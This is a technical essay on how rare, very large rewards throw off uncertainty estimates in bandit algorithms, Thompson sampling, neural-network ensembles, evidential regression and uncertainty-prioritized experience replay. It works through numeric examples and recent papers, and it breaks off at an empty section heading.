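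Because the sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, the squared standard error after n pulls averages exactly 999/n over many runs, but the standard error in a single run is rarely close to the true value. After 100 pulls, the true value is 3.16, while 90.5% of agents estimate 0, 9.1% estimate 10, and the rest estimate 14 or more. If an agent builds a 90% interval by going 1.645 estimated standard errors to each side of its sample mean, the interval covers the true mean in 9.5% of runs after 100 pulls and 63% after 1,000. Almost all the failures come from runs without a jackpot, where the interval has zero width.

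### A posterior that learns the noise level

An obvious fix for the Gaussian posterior is to treat the variance of the rewards as unknown, along with the mean. The standard model for this is the normal-inverse-gamma posterior. *Ballad* (2026) uses it for Thompson sampling in bandits that route tasks among language models during a search for heuristics. The rewards cannot be exactly normal because the method clips them at zero, and the paper calls the Gaussian likelihood a "working approximation" that keeps the updates easy to compute.

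The posterior has four parameters. The estimate of the mean is μ, and κ counts the observations behind it. The parameters a and b describe the noise. Each reward adds 1 to κ and 1/2 to a, while b grows by about half the sum of squared deviations. The posterior variance of the mean is

b / ((a − 1)κ).

Unlike θ/N, this expression depends on the rewards, through b. By itself the jackpot adds 495,000 to b.

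How strongly the agent reacts depends on how much weight it gives its initial estimate of the noise variance. That weight is equivalent to 2a observations. The table shows the posterior standard deviation of the mean for three agents with different values of a. All three start with b = a, which corresponds to a noise variance of about 1, and κ = 0.01.

| Weight of the prior on the noise | After 99 zeros | After the jackpot | After 900 more zeros |
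|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rewards | 0.014 | 9.95 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 rewards | 0.098 | 2.17 | 0.58 |
| 2 million rewards | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.039 |

Every entry lies between the fixed-noise Gaussian posterior and the sample standard error. With a weak prior, the model behaves almost exactly like the sample standard error after the jackpot. With a prior that carries as much weight as two million rewards, the jackpot raises the reported uncertainty by only about a fifth.

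Learning the noise level makes matters worse before the jackpot. After 99 zeros, the agent with the weak prior infers that this arm has hardly any noise and reports 0 ± 0.014. The true mean is then 70 reported standard deviations away, compared with 10 for the agent that never learned about noise. A prior that expects the right variance, 999, helps only if the agent gives it a lot of weight. With a weight of 2 rewards, the reported uncertainty after 99 zeros is 0.45, while with a weight of 2,000 it is 3.10, close to the true 3.18. The agent therefore has to trust its prior more than the first 99 rewards, which is reasonable only if it has other reasons to expect jackpots.

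*Ballad* also pulls every arm a minimum number of times before sampling begins. This warm-up protects against judging an arm on one or two rewards, but for an arm like the jackpot arm, it would have to last thousands of pulls to make a difference.

### When the variance is infinite

The jackpot arm's variance is large but finite, so its sample standard error eventually becomes reliable. The Pareto arm, with a tail index of 1.5, has infinite variance, so it has no finite standard error to estimate.

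Matsui, Mikosch and Wintenberger (2023), in *Self-Normalized Partial Sums of Heavy-Tailed Time Series*, set out how sums behave in this case. When the tail index α is below 2, the largest of n rewards and the deviation of their total from its expected value both grow on the same scale aₙ, which satisfies n × P(reward > aₙ) → 1. For the Pareto arm,

n × (1/(3aₙ))^1.5 = 1, so aₙ = n^(2/3)/3.

After 100 pulls, aₙ is about 7.2. Dividing aₙ by n gives the scale of the average's error, n^(−1/3)/3, which explains this arm's slow rate. This scale also means that one reward can shift the average by about as much as all other sources of error together.

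The sample standard error matches this rate better than the Gaussian posterior and the UCB1 bonus do. Matsui and colleagues show that the square root of the sum of squared rewards also grows like aₙ. Dividing it by n gives approximately the standard error, which therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), the same rate as the actual error, even if the agent doesn't know the tail index.

To turn a standard error into an interval, an agent needs to know how many standard errors the average is likely to be off by. That number is Student's t-statistic,

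t = (average − μ) / standard error,

and the usual intervals assume that t is roughly normal. Csörgő and Hu (2011), in *Weak convergence of self-normalized partial sums processes*, review when it is. Giné, Götze and Mason proved in 1997 that t approaches a standard normal distribution if and only if the rewards belong to the domain of attraction of the normal law, which means that their suitably scaled sums do too. All rewards with finite variance qualify, along with a few borderline cases in which the variance is infinite. The Pareto arm doesn't. For a tail index between 1 and 2, t approaches a different, non-normal distribution, whose shape depends on the tail index and on how the large values divide between the two sides.

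Csörgő and Hu also show that, in the normal case, the largest observation's share of the root sum of squares shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but that it does not when the tail index is below 2. A single reward may therefore account for much of the standard error, however long the agent pulls the Pareto arm.

The single-jackpot record shows what that does to t. Its average and its standard error are both J/n, so

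t = (J/n − μ) / (J/n) = 1 − μn/J,

which is always below 1 when the mean is positive. A dominant reward inflates the average and the standard error together, and an overestimate of this kind never looks significant. Underestimates are different. If the large rewards have not appeared, the average is too low and the standard error is too small as well, so t can be strongly negative.

On the Pareto arm, 37% of 100-pull runs include no reward from the top 1% of the distribution. In those runs, the average reward is typically about 0.79 and the standard error about 0.077. The true mean of 1 is then 2.7 standard errors above the estimate, so a 90% interval built with the normal multiplier usually misses it.

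*On the heavy-tailedness of Student's t-statistic* (Jonsson, 2011) shows that t is heavy-tailed in small samples. Unless the rewards are entirely discrete, its moment of order r can be finite only if r is below n − 1. Very large values of t are less of a problem in large samples. Jonsson cites a result of Giné, Götze and Mason that the self-normalised sum, a close relative of t, has sub-Gaussian tails whenever it converges to a limiting distribution, with a constant that depends on the rewards. An agent could in principle get correct coverage by replacing 1.645 with larger multipliers, different for each side. But it would need the tail index to choose them, and it may not have seen the rare rewards that reveal the index. Estimators designed for heavy tails avoid some of this difficulty.

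### The cost of understating the variance

Does any of this matter to an agent that only wants to find the best arm? Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give a worrying answer for algorithms that achieve the slowest possible growth of expected regret. They consider two arms with normal rewards and a UCB algorithm designed for a variance of σ², when the true variance is σ₀². The probability that the algorithm pulls the worse arm more than x times falls off as

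x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the assumed variance is right, the regret distribution already has a heavy tail, with exponent −1. If the assumed variance is too small, the tail is heavier, and expected regret grows as a power of the number of rounds T instead of logarithmically. The same holds for Thompson sampling with a Gaussian model.

Guo and colleagues prove a sharper version for two arms whose means differ by Δ. If the assumed variance θ is below the true variance σ², regret grows roughly as a power of T, T^(1 − θ/σ²). If θ is at or above σ², regret grows only logarithmically, as (2θ/Δ) ln T, so assuming too much variance raises the constant but doesn't change the kind of growth. In their simulations with 5,000 rounds, a gap of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 3, regret also rises much faster as θ drops below its best value than as it goes above it.

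If the agent understates the variance only slightly, the theorem matters only after a very large number of rounds. If it assumes 90% of the true variance, regret grows roughly as T^0.1, which, ignoring constants, overtakes ln T only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds. If it assumes half the true variance, regret grows roughly as √T, which exceeds ln T from the first round.

Heavy-tailed rewards can produce understatements by factors of hundreds. Take an agent that assumes a variance of 1 and chooses between the jackpot arm and the safe arm. As long as the jackpot arm has paid only zeros, its index is just the bonus, √(2 ln T / N), and this drops below the safe arm's 0.5 once N exceeds 8 ln T. With 10,000 rounds that is about 74 pulls, and the chance of no jackpot in 74 pulls is 93%. In general the chance is about

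e^(−0.001 × 8 ln T) = T^(−0.008).

Fan and Glynn's general formula covers the jackpot arm because it requires only that rewards have exponentially bounded tails. For these two arms, it gives an exponent of 0.0078, slightly less than the simple argument gives. Expected regret therefore grows almost linearly, as about T^0.992. Over a million rounds, about 90% of agents would settle on the safe arm, and the average loss would be roughly 450,000.

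Large regret here usually comes from a run of zeros on the better arm. Fan and Glynn prove that optimised algorithms whose model is correct also typically incur large regret by underestimating the best arm, because the averages of the worse arms stay close to their true means even when regret is large. They explain that an agent needs only about ln T unusually low rewards from the best arm to abandon it for most of T rounds. To stay with a worse arm because of an overestimate, it needs unusually high rewards throughout, about T of them. The second count assumes that no single reward can keep the average high for long, but a jackpot can do so for a while.

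Their remedy is to explore more by multiplying the assumed variance by 1 + b. This keeps regret logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the larger variance. For the jackpot arm and the safe arm, the same formula gives a threshold of about 128 for the assumed variance, above which regret no longer grows as a power of T. The threshold is well below the jackpot arm's true variance of 999 because the arm's rewards are never negative, so its average cannot fall below zero.

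With an assumed variance of 128, the agent pulls the safe arm about 1,024 ln T times. Over a million rounds, that is about 14,000 pulls and a regret of 7,000, far less than 450,000. But choosing 128 requires knowing both the size of the prize and how rare it is.

Guo and colleagues propose choosing θ from earlier data. They fit a simulator of the bandit, make many perturbed copies of it by resampling, and pick the θ that performs best on average across the copies. For normal rewards this leads to more exploration and lower regret than tuning on one fitted simulator. In their main experiment the earlier data consist of 25 rewards. If all 25 came from the jackpot arm, there would be a 97.5% chance that none of them was a jackpot. In that case the fitted simulator and every copy would have zero variance, so averaging over the copies would offer no protection.

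An earlier paper, *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (Fan and Glynn, 2021), gives a serious reason to qualify these results. It studies problems in which the gaps between arms are so small, relative to the number of rounds, that the agent cannot yet tell the arms apart with confidence. In that setting, the regret of Thompson sampling changes continuously, without a sudden jump, as the assumed variance departs from the true one, so a small misstatement does little harm. This agrees with the very long horizon computed above. For the jackpot arm, this setting corresponds to about (31.6/0.5)², or 4,000, rounds.

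The result is less reassuring for heavy tails than it looks from that number. It relies on an arm's accumulated reward behaving like Brownian motion, the continuous random path that sums of many small shocks approach. Over 4,000 pulls, the jackpot arm produces about four jackpots, so its accumulated reward looks like a few large steps. The Pareto arm's accumulated reward never approaches Brownian motion. Continuity also limits the harm only from small errors in the assumed variance, and an agent that assumes a variance of 1 for the jackpot arm is wrong by a factor of 999.

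### Thompson sampling with a wrong model

A posterior that narrows too quickly makes Thompson sampling explore too little, as *Priors Matter* (2025) notes in a study of Bayesian deep Q-learning. The problem is the model, not the sampling method. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that when the agent's prior is correct and the arms are independent, Thompson sampling chooses a suboptimal arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. The beta agent would have this guarantee if its arms' jackpot rates were drawn from its prior.

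With a wrong model, more data can make an agent certain of something false. Dai (2025), in an earlier working paper, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, considers an agent that chooses among finitely many models, all of which may be wrong. Under Thompson sampling, the expected posterior weight outside a set of "pseudo-true" models, which no rival beats for every action, shrinks exponentially with time. The agent's uncertainty about its models falls as quickly as if one of them were correct. In Dai's simulations, average regret levelled off at a constant, so total regret grew linearly, though performance remained fairly robust compared with a correct model.

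Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out every possible outcome for two arms and two models with normal rewards. If one model fits better for both arms, the agent settles on it. If each model fits better on the arm it recommends, the agent settles on one of them, and which one depends on chance. If each model fits worse on the arm it recommends, the agent switches between them forever and its uncertainty never disappears. Regret grows linearly in this last case and whenever the agent settles on a model that recommends the wrong arm. They expect that agents with many models will more often settle on one or a few than keep considering all of them.

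The jackpot arm gives a simple example of the case in which each model supports itself. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely models, both with normal rewards and a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic model gives the jackpot arm a mean of 0 and the safe arm a mean of 0.5. The optimistic model gives the jackpot arm 1.2 and the safe arm 0.4. Each pull of the jackpot arm adds an average of 0.48 nats to the log-odds in favour of the optimistic model, because 1.2 is closer than 0 to the arm's true mean of 1.

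But that average combines very unequal updates. A zero moves the log-odds by 0.72 towards the pessimistic model, while a jackpot moves them by 1,199 towards the optimistic one. After 99 zeros, the agent would be practically certain that the arm is worthless, with odds of e⁷¹ to 1. A jackpot on the next pull would make it practically certain of the opposite, with odds of e¹¹²⁸ to 1.

Under Thompson sampling, the agent is unlikely to see as many as 99 zeros. After ten zeros, the odds against the optimistic model are about 1,300 to 1, so the agent draws that model and pulls the jackpot arm about once in 1,300 rounds. Each pull of the safe arm, which always returns 0.5, makes the optimistic model slightly less likely. If no jackpot comes, the expected number of jackpot-arm pulls after the ten zeros is about 0.15, however long the agent runs.

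## What outliers do to neural network uncertainty estimates

So far, each arm has had its own record of rewards and its own formula for uncertainty. An agent that faces thousands of situations usually trains a neural network to predict rewards instead, so that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Networks have no simple formula for their uncertainty, so researchers have proposed many substitutes. The jackpot arm can still show how each substitute reacts to an outlier, because the network has only one prediction to learn for a single arm.

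### Ensembles that share their data

The networks in a deep ensemble, often five or ten, start from different random weights and train on the same data. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of their predictions.

Such networks are often trained to minimise the squared difference between prediction and reward, which teaches them to predict the average reward. After 99 zeros, ten fully trained ensemble members all predict 0. After a jackpot on pull 100, they all predict 10. Their disagreement is zero both times, but their error rises from 1 to 9.

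Incomplete training leaves some disagreement, but a jackpot doesn't increase it. Suppose each member holds a single estimate θ and updates it after every reward r by

θ ← θ + η(r − θ),

where η is a small step size. Subtracting one member's update from another's removes r, so each pull multiplies the gap between them by 1 − η, whatever the reward was. With η = 0.01 and starting estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement after 100 pulls is 0.37. If the hundredth pull pays the jackpot, every estimate rises by about 10 and the disagreement shrinks by 1%, exactly as it would after a zero. The disagreement is really a count of pulls, like the width of the fixed-noise Gaussian posterior.

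This cancellation is exact for any model that is linear in its parameters and trained on squared error. Deep networks are not linear, so a jackpot can somewhat change how much they disagree, especially on inputs unlike the training data. But there is no reason to expect that change to match what the agent has learned about the arm's mean.

### Ensembles that see different data

Ensemble members can disagree about a jackpot if some of them never see it. Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) trains each member on a different random part of the agent's experience. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee et al., 2025) uses a version in which each member learns from each observation with probability one half.

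After 99 zeros and a jackpot, a member that received the jackpot has about 50 rewards in its share and estimates a mean of about 20. A member that missed it estimates 0. If five of ten members received it, the ten estimates average about 10, and their disagreement is also about 10.

| | After 99 zeros | After the jackpot (pull 100) | After 900 more zeros (pull 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 1 | 9 | 0 |
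| Disagreement with shared data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement when each member sees half | 0 | about 10 | about 1 |
| Sample standard error | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The last two rows match because half the members estimate 2J/n and the other half estimate 0, where J is the prize and n is the number of pulls, so the standard deviation is J/n. The match doesn't depend much on an even split. In 89% of cases, between three and seven of the ten members receive the jackpot, and the disagreement is between about 9 and 10. In about one case in 1,000, no member receives it, and the ensemble learns nothing from it.

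When the agent draws the random subsets also matters. In their video game experiments, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues store with each observation the list of members that may learn from it. If the agent drew a new list each time it trained on a stored jackpot, a member's chance of still having missed it after ten rounds would be about 1 in 1,000. The members would then all have seen it, and most of their disagreement would disappear without any new data from the arm.

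The members of either kind of ensemble don't disagree before the first jackpot, since every subset of 99 zeros averages 0. The bootstrap, the statistical method that bootstrapped DQN is named after, has the same weakness. It draws n rewards from the record with replacement, averages them, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. A single jackpot among 100 rewards is missing from 37% of these resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears more than once in the rest. The averages have a standard deviation of about J/n, the same as the sample standard error. After 100 or 1,000 pulls, an interval covering the middle 90% of the bootstrap averages contains the jackpot arm's true mean no more often than one based on the standard error.

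With enough data, the bootstrap becomes reliable for the jackpot arm, but not for the Pareto arm. Athreya proved in 1987 that the bootstrap fails for averages of rewards with infinite variance. The distribution of resampled averages does not converge to the true distribution of the error, because it continues to depend on the few largest rewards in the record. The bootstrap's spread is at least about the largest reward divided by n. For the Pareto arm, the 90th percentile of the largest reward across runs is 7.8 times the 10th percentile, however large n becomes. Two agents with equally long records can therefore report very different uncertainties by luck. Arcones and Giné showed in 1989 that much smaller resamples avoid the problem, but the agent must then rescale the result to the full sample size. The right scaling depends on the tail index unless the agent divides by the sample's own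 spread.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Some learned estimators also try to measure the noise in single rewards, so that the agent doesn't explore an arm merely because it is noisy. Clements and colleagues proposed a popular method in 2020, which Carrasco-Davis and colleagues adopt. Each member of an ensemble predicts the whole distribution of rewards as a list of quantiles. The quantile θ_τ is the value that a fraction τ of rewards fall below. If ψ stands for a member of the ensemble, the total variance of all the predicted quantiles splits into

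aleatoric = Var over τ of (average of θ_τ over ψ)

epistemic = average over τ of (Var of θ_τ over ψ).

The aleatoric part is the spread of the ensemble's average distribution, and the epistemic part is how much the members disagree about each quantile.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues combine the two into an information gain. They start from a normal model with variance E for the unknown mean and A for the noise. One observation reduces the variance of the mean from E to EA/(E + A), and so reduces its entropy by

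½ ln(1 + E/A).

Suppose the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are both 1, so the gain is 0.35. An outlier then raises the aleatoric estimate to 100 but leaves the epistemic estimate unchanged. The gain falls to 0.005, and the agent acts as if it can learn little from the arm. If the noise really is 100 times as large, each pull is less informative, but the earlier rewards were less informative too, so the agent should also have become less sure of the mean.

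The split can go badly wrong for the jackpot arm. Suppose each of ten members predicts 100 quantiles and fits its share of the 100-pull record perfectly. The last row gives the arm's true noise variance and the true variance of an average over 100 pulls.

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members share all the data | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Each member sees half the data, and five see the jackpot | 4,900 | 5,000 | 0.35 |
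| True values | 999 | 10 | 0.005 |

Both ensembles give the same total, 9,900, which is the variance of the recorded rewards. The ensemble with shared data attributes all of it to noise. The other attributes about half to epistemic uncertainty, because five members predict a jackpot on 2% of pulls and the other five predict none. That half reflects disagreement about the top two quantiles, whereas the members' predictions of the arm's mean have a variance of only about 100. For an agent that needs to know the mean, the epistemic figure is therefore 50 times too large, even as a measure of disagreement within the ensemble.

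The results also depend on the number of quantiles. With m quantiles, the highest is at level 1 − 1/(2m). Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use 30 in their bandit experiment, so their highest is at 98.3%. If all members share the data, one jackpot in 100 pulls lies above that level, so every fitted quantile is still 0. An ensemble needs more than 500 quantiles to register a reward whose true probability is 1 in 1,000 per pull. With fewer, it would keep predicting a mean of 0 with no uncertainty of either kind, even after a million pulls. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues notice a mild form of this problem with normal rewards, where the quantiles slightly underestimate the variance because they miss low-probability regions.

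Even with perfect estimates, the information gain would not be a good measure of uncertainty about the mean. For the beta agent, which knows the prize, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance is 1/(a + b), where a and b are the counts of jackpots and zeros in its posterior. The ratio falls from 1/1,099 to 1/1,100 on the hundredth pull, whether or not that pull wins the jackpot. A jackpot nearly doubles both the agent's variance for the mean and the expected noise, so the two changes cancel in the ratio. The ratio estimates how much the agent would learn from one more pull in relative terms, so it doesn't reflect that the agent has nearly twice as much left to learn after a jackpot.

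### Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use the information gain to decide which past observations an agent should learn from again. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent usually stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. The established way to choose among these observations, prioritized experience replay (PER), favours those with a large temporal-difference error. This error is the reward plus the discounted value that the network predicts for the next state, minus the network's current prediction. For a bandit, it is the reward minus the estimate. PER tends to select noisy observations, because a noisy reward produces large errors even when the estimate of its mean is perfect.

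Their replacement, Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER), uses the information gain as the priority, but with an extra term in the epistemic estimate:

epistemic = (target − average prediction)² + disagreement.

The extra term addresses cases where an ensemble's members agree on a wrong answer. If all members start with the same weights, their disagreement is zero however little data they have been trained on, but their predictions still differ from the target.

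An outlier raises the gain through this term, but lowers it by raising the aleatoric estimate. Suppose the ensemble predicts 0 for the jackpot arm and both uncertainty estimates are 1. When the jackpot arrives, the squared distance is a million and the gain jumps from 0.35 to 6.9. Even if the aleatoric estimate immediately rises to 100, the gain is still 4.6. So the agent doesn't dismiss the jackpot as noise, which is an improvement on the plain ratio.

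But the term doesn't measure uncertainty about the mean either. Once the ensemble has learned the record's average of 10 and its variance of 9,900, the squared distance is 980,100 for the jackpot and 100 for each zero. The average over the record is 9,900, the same as the aleatoric estimate. More data won't shrink it, because each target contains the noise of a single reward. The information gain is now 2.3 for the jackpot and 0.005 for a zero, a ratio of 458 to 1. Under PER the ratio would be 99 to 1 (990 to 10). So on heavy-tailed rewards, a method designed to stop the agent from replaying noise can favour a single extreme reward more strongly than PER does.

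The published experiments did not test this case. In the bandit task, five arms all had a mean reward of 2 and normally distributed noise, with standard deviations that rose from 0.1 to 2.1. Over 10 random seeds, PER replayed the noisiest arms too often and learned the means least accurately. UPER did better than a priority based on counts, and nearly as well as an ideal priority that used the true distance from each mean. Because the noise is normal, even the noisiest arm gives a reward more than 10 from its mean only about once in 500,000 pulls.

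The gridworld task placed states with random, normally distributed rewards near the start of a maze and a larger, certain reward at the end. PER concentrated on the noisy states, while UPER replayed more of the later part of the route and learned faster. (The paper gives the number of runs as 300 in one place and 100 in another.)

The largest test covered 57 Atari games. An ensemble of ten predictors with UPER had a higher median score, relative to human players, than PER and several related agents. It also beat an identical ensemble that used temporal-difference errors as priorities, which is the most informative comparison because only the priority differed. Versions of the ensemble that replayed uniformly or used the epistemic estimate alone did worse than UPER too. Dividing by the noise therefore helped in these games, but the evidence is less solid than the number of games suggests,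 because each result averages only three seeds. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also tuned UPER on five games, including Asterix and Chopper Command, the two they single out for vastly better performance. Agents in this family normally clip every Atari reward to between −1 and 1, which removes jackpots before the network can learn from them.

### What disagreement leaves out

The failure of ensembles with shared data is an example of a more general problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, ask how much a network's prediction would vary if somebody repeated the experiment with new data and new random starting weights. By the law of total variance, this variance is the sum of a procedural part, from the randomness of training, and a data part, from the particular sample. A deep ensemble varies only the training,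 so it measures only the procedural part. For 100 pulls of the jackpot arm, the data part is 999/100, or about 10, but the procedural part is 0 for fully trained members, so the ensemble's estimate of the variance is 0.

To measure the missing part, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from a known curve with normal noise and trained 10 networks on each. They used the spread of all 200 networks' predictions as a reference. With 100 training points, the average reference variance was 0.041, while a deep ensemble gave 0.007 and a bootstrap ensemble 0.006. With 500 points, the reference was 0.013 and the two ensembles gave 0.004 and 0.003. Some Bayesian methods overestimated the variance. One gave 2.1 with 100 points, about 50 times the reference.

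Bootstrapping thus recovered little of the data part even without heavy tails. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a bootstrap can't go beyond the values in the data. Their reference would also be unreliable on the jackpot arm. Twenty datasets of 100 pulls contain two jackpots on average, but there is a 14% chance that they contain none, and then the reference would also be zero.

Their other argument concerns bias, by which they mean an error that remains after averaging over all possible datasets. Networks need regularisation, which keeps them from fitting every detail of their data, and this can make them systematically wrong. A network that also learns the noise level then mistakes its own error for noise. On average it learns

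noise estimate = true noise variance + (prediction − true mean)².

Suppose a network's prediction for the jackpot arm stayed at 10 over many further pulls. The network would learn a noise variance of 999 + 9² = 1,080, because its error of 9 would be counted as extra noise. If every member of the ensemble made the same error, their disagreement would be zero. Bias therefore raises the aleatoric estimate and leaves the epistemic estimate too low. In the experiments with the known curve, more data made the ensembles more confident even where their predictions remained wrong.

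The average reward is too low in most runs and far too high in a few, but these errors cancel out over many runs, so a jackpot's effect on the average is not bias in this sense. Because the two problems have different causes, a more flexible network could remove the bias but would still predict 10 after an early jackpot.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that although nobody can estimate epistemic uncertainty completely, we can test whether a particular model deserves trust. The proposed test applies to yes-or-no predictions from an ensemble, where each member assigns a probability to each case. Hoarau calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same set of probabilities, the actual frequency of "yes" equals the set's average. Equivalently, the members' average squared distance from that frequency equals their variance. Hoarau presents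 this as complementary to the argument about bias, and proves that the spread of a calibrated ensemble adds no information about the outcome beyond the average.

In Hoarau's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, two methods that create an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network scored among the best. Random forests scored worst among the methods the test was designed for. On simpler artificial data, a random forest's calibration error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50.

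The test is useful for finding wrong averages, but it says less about uncertainty than its name suggests. For a set of probabilities with average m and variance V, the average squared distance from the true frequency p is

(p − m)² + V.

Subtracting the reported variance V leaves (p − m)², so the score doesn't depend on the size of the reported uncertainty. If an ensemble doubled all its spreads but kept the same averages, its calibration error would stay the same.

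Errors about rare events can also look small when measured in probabilities. Suppose many agents each pull the jackpot arm 100 times and predict, with no internal disagreement, that the next pull will pay with the frequency they have observed. Their calibration error is 0.00001, far below the random forest's 0.007. But if the prize is 1,000, the same predictions imply a root-mean-square error of 3.2 in estimating the arm's mean reward, which is 1.

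### Evidential regression

Training ten networks is expensive, and an influential earlier proposal tried to get both kinds of uncertainty from one. In the method of Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, a network outputs four numbers for each input: a prediction γ and three parameters υ, α and β. These describe a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, the same family as the posterior that learns the noise level. The two uncertainties are

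aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(υ(α − 1)).

In the bandit posterior, the parameter that corresponds to υ counts observations, but here the network outputs υ as an estimate of how much evidence supports its prediction. To discourage inflated estimates, Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, λ × |reward − γ| × (2υ + α), which grows with both the size of the error and the estimated evidence.

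A jackpot therefore moves the network's estimates in the right direction: an error of 1,000 makes the penalty for a high υ very large, and lowering υ raises the epistemic estimate relative to the aleatoric one. A run of zeros has no such effect, because if the network predicts 0 and every reward is 0, the penalty is zero however large the network's evidence estimate is.

How far the estimate moves is largely arbitrary, though. Apart from the penalty, the loss measures how well the predicted distribution fits the rewards, and for a given α this fit depends on β and υ only through β(1 + υ)/υ. With α = 2, for example, β = 1, υ = 1 and β = 1.98, υ = 99 fit any data equally well, but the epistemic variance is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The data determine only the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, so the penalty decides how much of that sum is epistemic. Amini and colleagues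 found that the network is overconfident when λ is zero and inflates its uncertainty when λ is too high.

On nine benchmark datasets, their method matched or beat ensembles and dropout (another way of creating random variation within one network) on a standard score for predicted distributions. But that score, too, depends only on the sum of the two uncertainties, not on how it is split between them. Bengs, Meinert, Jürgens and their colleagues later examined the problem in detail. Jiménez and colleagues summarise those papers as showing that regularisation tightly controls the epistemic estimates, which are meaningful only relative to one another. In Jiménez and colleagues' own experiment, the evidential estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013 as the data grew from 100 points to 500, while the reference fell from 0.041 to 0.013, so their agreement at 500 points looks like a coincidence.

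### Why large models may stop disagreeing

Disagreement can also vanish for reasons unrelated to outliers. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained image classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data. They expected large models with little data to have the most epistemic uncertainty, because many different parameter settings of a large model can fit a few examples. On CIFAR-10, they found a dip in uncertainty for these models instead. For an ensemble of ten moderate-sized networks, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data up to about 1,000 training images, then began to fall. In some configurations, using the uncertainty to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones worked worse than chance.

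Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause open. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that it is averaging. If each member of an ensemble is the average of many networks, the members become more alike as the number of networks in each grows, and their disagreement approaches zero. Kirsch proves this for explicit ensembles of ensembles and confirms it by grouping 24 image classifiers in different ways. Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network also behaves like an ensemble, because it averages over many parts of itself. In support, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and found that they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch notes that other explanations remain possible.

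Averaging could make the problem with jackpots worse. Suppose an agent replaces each of the ten members that see half the data with an average of 25 such members. The disagreement after a jackpot would fall from about 10 to about 2, because averaging 25 independent estimates divides their standard deviation by five. The data and the actual error would stay the same. The same fall would happen with ordinary rewards, so shrinking disagreement in a large model is not by itself evidence that outliers caused it.

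### Heavy-tailed errors without heavy-tailed rewards

In tasks with many steps, a network can be trained on outliers even if no single reward is extreme. Its targets include its own predictions for later states, so mistakes in those predictions affect what it learns next. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) plots the temporal-difference errors of agents controlling simulated robots. The errors were not normally distributed, and their tails looked heavier late in training than at the start.

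These plots combine errors from many states, which can itself produce heavy tails. If half the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and half are normal with standard deviation 10, the mixture has an excess kurtosis of 2.9. Excess kurtosis is a standard measure of tail weight and is 0 for a normal distribution. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the combined errors and the errors in one state. The plots show that a single normal distribution fits badly, but not that any individual state has heavy-tailed errors.

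Their method lets the network predict a shape parameter β for each situation, using an error density proportional to e^(−|error|^β). A β of 2 gives a normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. An error of 1,000 adds a million to the loss when β is 2 but only about 32 when β is 0.5, so large errors push β down. As β falls from 2 to 0.5, the implied noise variance rises from 0.5 to 120. Outliers therefore raise the noise estimate, as they should. But every moment of this distribution is finite, so it can't represent an arm like the Pareto arm.

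Kim and colleagues handle epistemic uncertainty separately, with five networks that each estimate the value of the same action. They compute the variance of the five temporal-difference errors and multiply it by

1 / (κ/5 + 1.5),

where κ is the estimated excess kurtosis of the five errors. The factor comes from a result about estimating a variance with the smallest mean squared error. Heavy tails make variance estimates unreliable, and shrinking an unreliable estimate reduces its typical error. When κ is 0, the factor is 0.67. If four networks agree exactly and the fifth differs, κ comes out as 5 whatever the size of the difference, and the factor falls to 0.4. For the same raw variance, an outlier among the networks thus lowers the uncertainty estimate by 40%. The training method gives more weight to observations with low uncertainty, so such an observation counts for more. The raw variance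 does rise when one network moves away from the others, and a large enough difference outweighs the correction.

Kim and colleagues call this correction a heuristic and note that five errors are too few to estimate kurtosis well. The correction often performed about as well as the simpler version without kurtosis. The shape parameter improved learning on several tasks and had mixed results on others, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many seeds the results average. An unusually large reward would have no direct effect on the variance across the five networks. The same reward enters all five errors, so it cancels when the method compares them, as in any ensemble with shared data.

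## How jackpots steer what the agent samples next

The agents described so far pulled the jackpot arm a fixed number of times, regardless of the rewards. In practice, a bandit agent decides after every reward whether to pull the arm again, so a jackpot also affects how much data the agent collects. A jackpot raises the arm's estimated mean, which makes the agent pull the arm more often, and the extra pulls shrink any reported uncertainty that depends on the number of pulls.

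### A greedy agent and the safe arm

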